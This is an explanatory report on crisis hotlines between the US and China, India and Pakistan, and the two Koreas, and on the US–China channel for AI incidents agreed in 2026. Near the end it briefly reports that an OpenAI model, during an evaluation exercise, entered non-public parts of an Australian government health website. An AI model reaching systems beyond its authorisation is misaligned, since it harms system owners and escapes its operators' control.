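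Milley described the calls to the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2021. He said that he had made the first, on 30 October 2020, on the instructions of Defense Secretary Mark Esper. China asked for another call on 31 December, and the two generals spoke on 8 January 2021. The request came before Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, so the riot did not prompt it. The eight days between the request and the conversation show how slow the procedure can be even when both sides want to talk.

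Li could not check what Milley told him about Trump's intentions, but he could compare it with what Chinese intelligence saw of American forces, and each quiet day after the call made it more believable. Milley also asked for nothing that would have embarrassed Beijing. He offered information that Chinese leaders badly wanted, whereas the American caller wanted forgiveness in 1999, the return of a crew in 2001, and calm after shooting down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

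### Officers who need permission to speak

American officials often say that Chinese officers are not allowed to talk. According to Pacific Forum, senior PLA leaders have no authority to speak for themselves to foreigners in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland add that information moves down the Chinese system more easily than up, and that a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to pick up the phone until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

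The limited authority of China's defence minister makes this worse. The American defence secretary runs the Pentagon and stands directly below the president in the chain of command, while his Chinese counterpart is mostly a military diplomat. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the recent minister Dong Jun did not sit on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. A minister in that position can pass on an American secretary's message but can decide very little.

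This is a good explanation for delays in the first hours after a surprise. Beijing was not expecting a collision off Hainan on a Sunday morning, and 12 hours is not long for a committee that has to find out what happened, agree on a position and get the leader's approval. Soviet leaders had been nearly as slow during the Six-Day War.

The need for permission from above explains the longer silences badly. Pelosi's trip had been in the news for weeks, so Chinese leaders had plenty of time to decide what their generals could say. Jiang did not need a superior's permission to take Clinton's call in 1999, though he may have wanted his colleagues' agreement. In 2023 the defence ministry gave a public reason for refusing, so somebody had decided to refuse.

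Beijing can also authorize officers in advance to talk to a rival army in real time. Chinese and Indian forces have at least six hotlines along their disputed border, and brigade and battalion commanders use them to calm minor clashes as they happen. The Jamestown Foundation describes these as the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure.

### Refusal as a signal

Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes that "China deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve" and to exert pressure "to prevent accidental escalation". On this view, an American president who cannot get through learns how seriously Beijing takes the matter, and so behaves more carefully.

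Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the region, told senators in February 2023 that China opens and closes vital channels to show pleasure or displeasure. He called the lack of crisis communication "really dangerous". China treats its neighbours in much the same way, agreeing to a naval hotline with Vietnam while relations were good and leaving calls from the Philippines unanswered when relations were bad.

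The signalling explanation fits August 2022 best, because Beijing announced that it was cancelling talks as a punishment. It also fits Belgrade and the balloon. It fits Hainan less well, since Chinese leaders probably did not know on the first day what they wanted to signal. The two explanations are compatible, since a long silence most likely starts as indecision and becomes policy once the leaders have met.

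The Jamestown Foundation suggests that Washington can infer from an unanswered call that Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation, since they respond when they are worried. The known cases are consistent with this. Chinese leaders took Milley's call when they feared an attack and refused Austin's when they did not.

Relying on this rule would be risky, though, because all of these episodes ended without fighting and so cannot show what Beijing would do on the edge of a war. If Chinese leaders were frightened but still arguing over what to say, the line would be just as quiet as if they were calm. An American president who took the silence for calm might keep doing whatever was frightening them.

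### Whether a crisis line encourages American patrols

Freeman and McFarland's title comes from the Chinese objection that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders". The United States regularly sends ships and surveillance planes close to the Chinese coast and to reefs that China claims. Each patrol risks a collision, which could start a crisis that Washington does not want. If a telephone call can quickly end the crisis, the patrols become less risky for Washington, which may then send more of them or send them closer. Beijing wants the patrols to stop, so it has a reason to leave the risk in place.

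Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese leaders worry effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", especially close-range surveillance. Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, writes that preventing incidents is only one aim of crisis management between major powers, and that another is "limiting the adversary at the lowest cost" while keeping one's own forces free to act.

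The logic is partly sound, since people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. It may also explain why China accepts working hotlines with India. Both armies patrol the same mountains, so a hotline protects them equally. The situation with the United States is less equal, because American aircraft routinely fly surveillance missions off China's coast, while Chinese aircraft do not routinely fly them off California.

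However, the record fits this argument poorly. American patrols do not seem to depend on whether anyone answers the telephone. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China about five weeks after the Hainan collision and continued them through the years of unanswered calls. If silence was meant to make the patrols too risky, it has not worked. The argument fits the balloon incident even less well, because the intruding aircraft was Chinese and a quick conversation would have protected Beijing from the consequences of its own flight.

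American officials respond mainly by pointing to the danger. Lyle Morris, who handled China policy at the Pentagon from 2019 to 2021, told Knickmeyer that he feared another collision like the one near Hainan in 2001, at a time of much greater hostility. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the region, urged Chinese leaders to "rethink their previous ambivalence" about crisis management, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported. He had also complained that the hotline had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". Neither man really answers the Chinese objection, which is that the patrols are dangerous and should therefore end. A better reply is that a hotline would protect China too, since the only person who died in the 2001 collision was a Chinese pilot.

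### What Beijing would rather discuss

Many Chinese analysts also doubt that hotlines matter much. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defense University write that such measures cannot guarantee that problems get solved in time, "nor can they address the deeper or more fundamental contradictions". They think governments often proposed these measures to protect their image and win over international opinion.

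Chinese officials see the deeper conflicts with the United States as political. At an embassy reception in July 2026, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, listed four "red lines": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. His government tends to see a request for a hotline as a way of avoiding these disputes, while Americans see it as a sensible precaution whatever the two sides think of each other.

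Hu Bo adds that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is still the weaker side, so openness is riskier for it. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly argues that China puts a secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons ahead of reassuring its rival, and protects that ability partly through secrecy. A frank call about what its forces are doing would undermine that secrecy. This argument weakens as China's arsenal grows, and it never applied very well to crises over a balloon or an embassy.

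Some Chinese scholars want more hotlines. Hu Bo has proposed one between theatre commanders, and Liu Mei has called for one between the two countries' coast guards. Zhang Tuosheng, cited in CSIS's *Don't Blink*, argues that the lack of crisis-management arrangements makes military conflict more likely. Reluctance to use hotlines is therefore not a fixed feature of Chinese strategic thought, though these scholars don't decide whether a minister takes a call.

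Beijing still negotiates lines it is reluctant to use, often just after a crisis, when both governments want to repair relations. Talks in 1996 led to the presidential link. In 2014, after a quarrel over Chinese hacking, the two militaries signed two agreements, one on notifying each other of major activities and one on safe behaviour. Freeman and McFarland conclude that the negotiations are useful to Beijing in themselves and that Washington should not expect the resulting lines to work in an emergency.

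There are several proposals for dealing with unanswered calls. One is for designated officials to meet quietly and regularly, as officials from the two governments did from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971. Another, from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, is a text line on which a junior officer can confirm that a message has arrived without answering it. The text line would help a great deal if Chinese officers lack permission to speak. It would help less if China's leaders are refusing on purpose, but they would at least have the American explanation in front of them.

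### Contacts since November 2023

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to restore the military contacts China had cut off the year before. The White House said that the policy talks, the MMCA meetings and the theatre commanders' calls would all resume, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. On 21 December the two countries' top officers spoke by video. A Chinese spokesman, Wu Qian, said the call had "yielded positive and constructive outcomes" and asked Washington to act "on the basis of equality and respect", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

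The policy talks followed in January 2024 and the MMCA talks in early April. Later that month Austin spoke to Dong Jun by video and, according to a Pentagon summary, again raised the calls between theatre commanders. The first of those calls, which took ten months to arrange, took place in September between Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, and General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. A scheduled call is not a hotline, and the Jamestown Foundation found no record of a standing line between Chinese theatre commanders and anyone else.

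The thaw ended in November 2024, when Dong declined to meet Austin, the first such break in a year (Robertson, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, 2024). Beijing was angry about American arms sales to Taiwan.

A year later Dong met Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in Malaysia. In a statement quoted by The Watch, Hegseth announced that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate any problems". The two ministries had already had a telephone link for 17 years. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

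Contacts did increase in 2026. At the July reception where Xie listed the red lines, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026). Smith's claim is plausible, since even a small improvement would surpass the low points of 2022 and 2023, but it is based on meetings held outside a crisis. Nobody has had to use the lines in a serious crisis since the balloon incident.

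During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to a statement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summit also produced the agreement on a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

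A US-Chinese working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Xanthi Carras, a Pentagon official who handles China policy, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but the meeting was the fourth, according to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If the series began with the working group that the two sides set up in 2020, they have met in only about half the years since.

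By the middle of November, Washington and Beijing had still not signed the memorandum. The South China Morning Post, in a report relayed by the Russian magazine Profile, blamed the slow progress on disagreements within the American administration. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which Washington asks for a line and Beijing hesitates. The negotiators hoped to have something ready for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two leaders held hands and hugged briefly there, but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

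Neither government appears to have announced a signing since. They have not published the text either, so it is unclear whether the memorandum would oblige anyone to answer a call.

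## Military lines between India and Pakistan and between the two Koreas

The armies of India and Pakistan talk every week whether or not they have anything to report, and for long periods the two Koreas talked twice a day. Generals and duty officers run these lines, rather than political leaders. American officials, by contrast, usually try their lines to Beijing after something has gone wrong, and Chinese leaders often decline the call.

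### The line between the Indian and Pakistani armies

The Indian and Pakistani armies each have a director-general of military operations (DGMO), a general who oversees current operations from headquarters. Most accounts date the hotline between the two DGMOs to 1971, after the war in which Pakistan lost Bangladesh. The armies used it little until the early 1990s, when they began weekly calls, normally on Tuesdays. Staff officers handle most of these calls, and the generals speak directly when something serious has happened.

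The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs) usually use their hotline to discuss the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries and across which their soldiers have fired at each other for decades. A DGMO can do a lot to limit the firing because his office sends orders to the units there. In February 2021 the two DGMOs renewed a ceasefire along the line, and it largely held for four years. Intelligence officials from the two countries had reportedly met in secret beforehand, so the DGMOs were probably carrying out a decision that others had made. The DGMOs have no authority over the disputes behind the shooting, chiefly who should rule Kashmir and whether Pakistan supports militants there.

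### 10 May 2025, hour by hour

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group that it says Pakistan trains, and on 7 May began Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on what it called terrorist camps. Pakistan retaliated, and the two sides were soon striking each other's military bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

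India told foreign governments that it would talk to Pakistan only through the DGMOs, "and nothing beyond that", in the words of an unnamed source quoted by Magzter. The Indian army says it contacted the Pakistani DGMO soon after the first strikes and that he rebuffed it. The fighting continued until 10 May. The table uses Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
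| Early morning | India strikes Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan strikes Indian ones |
| 12:37 p.m. | Pakistan's High Commission in New Delhi asks the Indian foreign ministry for a call between the DGMOs |
| 3:35 p.m. | The DGMOs speak and agree to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air |
| 5:00 p.m. | The ceasefire takes effect |
| About 5:25 p.m. | President Donald Trump announces it and says the United States mediated |
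| About 6:00 p.m. | India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, confirms it without mentioning the United States |
| Late evening | India and Pakistan accuse each other of violations |

Randhir Jaiswal, the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman, said the request for the call came at 12:37, according to The Wire's *India's First Official Rejection of Trump's Account of the Ceasefire*. He said the Pakistanis had at first been unable to connect the hotline "for technical reasons", and that the time of the call then depended on when India's director general of military operations (DGMO) was free.

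Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian DGMO, gave a slightly different account in The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). He said his counterpart's message reached him on the hotline while he and his colleagues were reviewing the previous night's events. Both accounts can be true if the line recovered, or if it could carry a short message before it could carry a conversation. But if Jaiswal is right, the hotline failed on the day it was most needed, and the request had to go through diplomats.

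Ghai and the Pakistani DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, agreed in one call to a ceasefire starting 85 minutes later, which gave both headquarters time to pass on the order. The ceasefire did not hold at once. That night Misri complained of "repeated violations", as DW (2025) reported, and Pakistan's foreign ministry blamed India. Ghai sent his counterpart a hotline message about the violations. The two generals had arranged to speak again at noon on 12 May, but spoke at about 5 p.m. Pakistan said then that it would not take the conflict further, according to IANS's *India, Pakistan DGMOs talk on hotline for border calmness restoration*.

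### Three accounts of the ceasefire

American officials say the United States ended the fighting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he and Vice President JD Vance had been in touch with top officials in both countries (Joles and Kuchay, 2025). Trump has since said several times that the two sides stopped after he urged them to focus on a trade deal.

India says that its strikes on the air bases made Pakistan willing to stop, and that the DGMOs then worked out the date, time and wording between themselves. *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (The Week, 2025) reports that foreign minister S. Jaishankar told members of parliament the same. India has long refused outside mediation of its disputes with Pakistan, and it denied having agreed to the talks "at a neutral site" that Rubio had announced.

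Pakistan thanked Trump, but its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, also said that his military had responded to a call from the Indian military, DW reported. That seems to contradict India's claim that Pakistan called first. Sharif may have meant India's approach after the first strikes, in which case Pakistan responded three days later.

The three accounts conflict less than they appear to. The DGMOs certainly fixed the terms, but neither general could have ended the fighting without his government's permission, and American pressure may have helped secure it. Washington was at least well informed, since Trump announced the ceasefire before either country did. General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's top military officer during the fighting, hinted in August 2026 that Pakistan had passed the details to Washington (Hindustan Times, *‘It didn’t leak from us’*, 2026). If he is right, Washington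 was in close contact with at least one side that afternoon, which makes an American role more likely.

Chauhan also undermined part of the official Indian account. In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), he says Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had achieved their purpose, whereas Jaiswal had said that Indian force compelled it to stop. Chauhan added that India had planned more waves of strikes and wanted to meet its objectives first. The three hours between the request and the call may therefore have had less to do with Ghai's availability than Jaiswal suggested. A government that thinks it is winning has a reason to answer slowly, and a hotline does not remove that reason. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* criticises Chauhan for dismissing outside mediation and glossing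 over the risk of nuclear escalation.

Serving officials from both governments have since joined unofficial talks on how to communicate in a crisis, held in Colombo in June 2026, according to Yousaf's *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (2026). On 2 October Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians at the border, and India said those involved had crossed illegally. Each government summoned the other's senior diplomat the next day, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026). The DGMOs may also have spoken, but a private call between generals would not have let either government show its anger publicly.

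### The Korean lines

North and South Korea fought a war from 1950 to 1953 that ended in an armistice but no peace treaty. For the next 18 years they had no telephone line between them. Red Cross officials opened the first on 22 September 1971 at Panmunjom, a village in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land that separates the two countries. *Hotlines between Two Koreas* (Boo and Moon, 2021) counts 50 lines set up since then, including 33 through Panmunjom. Most served a practical purpose, such as air traffic control or running a joint industrial park at Kaesong, in the North.

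The two Korean militaries opened three lines near the west coast in September 2002 and three near the east coast in December 2003, at first to help people cross the border safely on new roads and railways. In August 2005 they added three more to prevent clashes in the West Sea, where the two sides dispute the boundary. Officers also used the lines to give notice of flights near the border and to share information about illegal fishing boats.

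When the lines were working, the liaison office called at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, and the militaries called at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. every day, according to Yang in *North's Communication Refusal... Provocation Steps Anticipated*. In early 2020, the two navies also checked a ship-to-ship radio network each morning.

The best evidence that a hotline has calmed a Korean crisis comes from 2002, before any of the military lines existed. On 29 June a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean vessel in the West Sea, and the battle killed six South Koreans and 13 North Koreans. The North quickly sent a hotline message, presumably over a line between the two intelligence agencies that had opened in 2000, expressing regret and blaming "people of lower ranks on the local level". Boo and Moon call this message vital to preventing escalation. Their source is the memoir of Lim Dong-won, a former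 South Korean intelligence chief. The president had told him to explore such a line, so he had some interest in its success. South Korea could not check who had ordered the attack, but it was pursuing reconciliation and hosting the football World Cup, and the message gave it a reason not to retaliate.

### When North Korea stopped answering

Boo and Moon list seven times between 1971 and 2020 when North Korea cut the lines, for a total of about 12 years. North Korea has cut them twice more since. The dates in the right-hand column are for the liaison line, and the military lines sometimes reopened later.

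| Calls stopped | Occasion | Calls resumed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1976 | North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes at Panmunjom | February 1980 |
| September 1980 | Talks on a meeting of prime ministers failed | September 1984 |
| November 2008 | Seoul co-sponsored a UN resolution on human rights in the North | August 2009 |
| May 2010 | Seoul imposed sanctions over the sinking of its warship *Cheonan* | January 2011 |
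| March 2013 | UN sanctions and US–South Korean exercises | July 2013, after a brief return in June |
| February 2016 | Seoul closed the Kaesong industrial park after a nuclear test | January 2018 |
| June 2020 | Activists in the South sent propaganda leaflets across the border | July 2021 |
| August 2021 | US–South Korean exercises | October 2021 |
| April 2023 | No reason given | Not resumed |

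Nearly all of these cutoffs were political protests, and the lines usually reopened when relations improved. In 2021 the two Korean leaders exchanged letters and agreed to restore them. The line between the intelligence agencies had stayed open throughout, according to Michigan Public (2021), so Pyongyang could protest while keeping a private channel to Seoul.

The latest silence began on 7 April 2023 and has lasted more than three and a half years. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung said that all channels with the North, including the emergency hotlines, had been cut (Xinhua, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026). On 21 September a land mine in the DMZ injured three South Korean soldiers. South Korea and the UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the southern side of the armistice, concluded that North Korea had planted mines there deliberately.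 The North called the findings fabricated.

A month later Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, complained that the South had again used warning loudspeakers and fired shots at the border. She warned that North Korean guards would show "no mercy" if such shots did any harm, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to build communication channels to prevent border clashes* (2026). The two sides disagree about where the border runs, so a patrol may cross it accidentally. With a working line, a duty officer could ask the other side to call its soldiers back before anyone fired.

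On 23 October, South Korea offered military talks on the border. On 5 November, a spokesman for UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for military communications to resume, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026).

### The UN Command's pink telephone

The UN Command has had its own line to the North Korean army at Panmunjom since 1998. The UN Command's telephone is bright pink. North Korea cut this line too, in March 2013, and restored it in July 2018. While the line was down, UN Command officers sometimes had to read messages across the border through a megaphone.

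Officers check the line between the UN Command and the North Korean army at 9:30 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., according to Stilwell in *One Navy officer and a pink phone prevent all-out war*. They also use it to pass messages, 86 of them in one year according to The Statesman's *UN Command passes 86 messages N Korea via direct communication line*. The line stayed open when North Korea cut off communication with Seoul in June 2020. The twice-daily contacts were continuing in December 2024, according to Trembath (2024) in *The United Nations Command-Korean People's Army Hotline*. North Korea may keep the line open because the armistice is with the UN Command, or because a quarrel with Seoul is easier to manage if it can still reach the Americans.

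The line does not guarantee a prompt answer. In July 2023 an American soldier, Travis King, ran across the border at Panmunjom, and the North did not respond at first when the Americans tried the pink telephone, according to DW's *North Korea 'not returning calls' on missing US soldier*. Within a week the UN Command's deputy commander said a conversation had begun.

### What routine calls add

Routine calls reveal faults and keep staff in practice, as the hourly tests do on the Moscow–Washington link, but calls on the Asian military lines are less frequent. A fault could go unnoticed for up to 17 hours overnight on the Korean lines, and for nearly a week on the Indian–Pakistani line if nobody tested it between the Tuesday calls. More frequent checks are meant to catch failures like the one Jaiswal described on 10 May 2025.

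Officers who talk regularly also learn whom to ask for, how to recognize the other side's usual requests and how to record an agreement. That probably helped the two DGMOs settle a ceasefire in a single call, though by then their governments must have wanted one.

Regular calls also make silence informative. When an American secretary of defense cannot reach Beijing, he may not know whether anyone has seen his request. Seoul had much less doubt in April 2023, when North Korea missed calls on the liaison line and the military lines on the same morning. A single technical fault was unlikely to explain that. By the fourth day, officials thought the silence was probably deliberate, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Communication Line Remains Unresponsive Until Today*. They suspected a protest against military exercises and a UN human rights report. On 13 April the North tested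 a new intercontinental missile. The silence may have been a warning sign, but a weak one, because North Korea also tested missiles in months when it was answering calls.

Even when a hotline works, the other side may not reply to messages sent over it. South Korea used the military line to protest North Korean artillery fire in November 2019 and a shooting at a guard post in May 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Inter-Korean Military Communications Cut Off Again After 2 Years (Comprehensive)* reported that the North replied to neither protest, although its officers were answering the daily calls.

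Routine calls also make the line more useful for political pressure. Beijing can show displeasure by refusing a call only when somebody is calling, but Pyongyang could ignore a scheduled call on any morning without losing anything, and be sure that Seoul would notice within minutes. India and Pakistan have had less reason to refuse calls. Both armies have soldiers within range of the other's guns, and India, which rejects outside mediators, would be giving up the one channel it was willing to use in May 2025.

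When North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in April 2023, officials in Seoul asked what had changed in Pyongyang. After years of unanswered calls, another one would not help them tell an ordinary day from the eve of an attack.

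## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm because it malfunctions, is misused or acts outside its operators' control. The two governments had been talking about AI on and off since 2024. Each described the channel in a single sentence, which leaves open most of the details that determined whether older hotlines worked.

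### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI risks in November 2023, at the same meeting near San Francisco where they restored military contacts. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

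In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any sign of wanting to give a machine that decision, and neither offered the other a way to check that it was keeping its word. The statement also covered only one use of AI, so it would have no bearing on how either government responded if an AI system broke into a power company's network.

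President Donald Trump revived the talks during a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when the two sides agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists published by Stanford, referred less confidently to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

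On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), the expected topics for Xi's September visit included the risks of the most advanced models and intellectual property protection. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators also predicted tighter American controls on Chinese AI. The US Commerce Department did tighten controls in November, but this does not show that the commentators were right about Washington's motive for the talks.

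### A proposal at the trade talks

The incident channel came out of meetings that were mostly about trade. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) says the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's commerce ministry said that week that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

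Xi met Trump on 24 September and said the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The White House announced a formal AI agreement late on Friday night. For most of that day, the summit had seemed to produce nothing formal on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published that afternoon by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, described the meeting as having ended "without a formal AI agreement".

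### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published the American text in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on Saturday with the Chinese text in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The military memorandum on crisis communication appears separately at the end.

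| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
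| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The sentences otherwise match almost word for word, so the negotiators probably agreed on a common text. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the New York meeting as the first. The difference between "by" and "in" is small, though the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October.

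The different names for the technology are more puzzling. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as Chinese official accounts still did in November. Xi may have gone along with Trump's term in conversation without expecting his officials to adopt it, or the White House may have overstated what he said.

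Trump chose the term "superintelligence", or "SI", because he dislikes the word "AI", but he means the same technology. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms humans at almost everything. Under that definition, the American text would limit the channel to such systems. The negotiators almost certainly did not intend this, since Bessent uses "SI" for models that exist now. But the text will not help an official decide whether a failure counts as an "SI incident".

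### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the Chinese department responsible, without naming it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the AI dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and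 for keeping humans in command of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they would also create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of what they said about AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's own view and does not mention an agreement or military operations. The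 Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but the evidence for it is stronger because both governments published it.

Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions the dialogue or the incident channel. Two days before the meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). A caption in an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on a Chinese business news site on 24 November, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. The dialogue had therefore probably not taken place by then, and it is unclear whether it took place in the last six days of November. American officials could argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the promised exchange, though nobody seems to have said so.

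There was also no clear evidence that the channel was working. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and no later statement from the Shenzhen meeting describes it as open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What neither government has specified

The September texts do not define "incident." Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the texts also do not specify what notice each side would give the other. EconoTimes found that, by mid-November, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

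American officials have described the condition for sending an alert in different ways. In New York they proposed a system for threats to national security, while in his November speech Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a government's own models. These definitions would cover different events. If a criminal used an American model to disable a Chinese hospital's computers, that would be a serious incident involving an American model, but perhaps not a threat to China's national security. If Chinese engineers found an AI agent in their power grid and could not tell whose it was, they would have a national security problem, but neither government would know whether it had anything to report under Bessent's definition. The Chinese word for "incident", *shijian*, adds a little more uncertainty because it can also mean "event".

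The texts do not name an office at either end. Bessent has spoken for the American side, but the Treasury does not run cyber operations or oversee AI laboratories. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry led the Geneva talks in 2024 and now refers questions elsewhere. The economic officials around He Lifeng may have taken over, since they held the New York talks, but neither government has confirmed this. An economic official who was alerted to an intrusion at night would have to find someone who knew whether it was a military operation, and that person might not have permission to talk to a foreigner.

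The texts also set no deadline for sending or answering an alert, although Bessent wants alerts to be swift and the Defense Telephone Link has a 24-hour limit for replies. They also do not specify whether the government responsible must stop the model, hand over records or help repair the damage. By contrast, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents obliged a weapon's owner to try to make it harmless.

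Some vagueness is reasonable this early, as it was in 1963, and AI incidents are probably harder to list in advance than nuclear ones. But the 1963 memorandum settled who would receive messages, while Washington and Beijing had not said who would receive an AI alert nearly eight weeks after the September summit.

### The case for a channel

Supporters mainly want to prevent misattribution, in which one government mistakes an accident for an attack by the other. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect Washington of ordering the intrusion.

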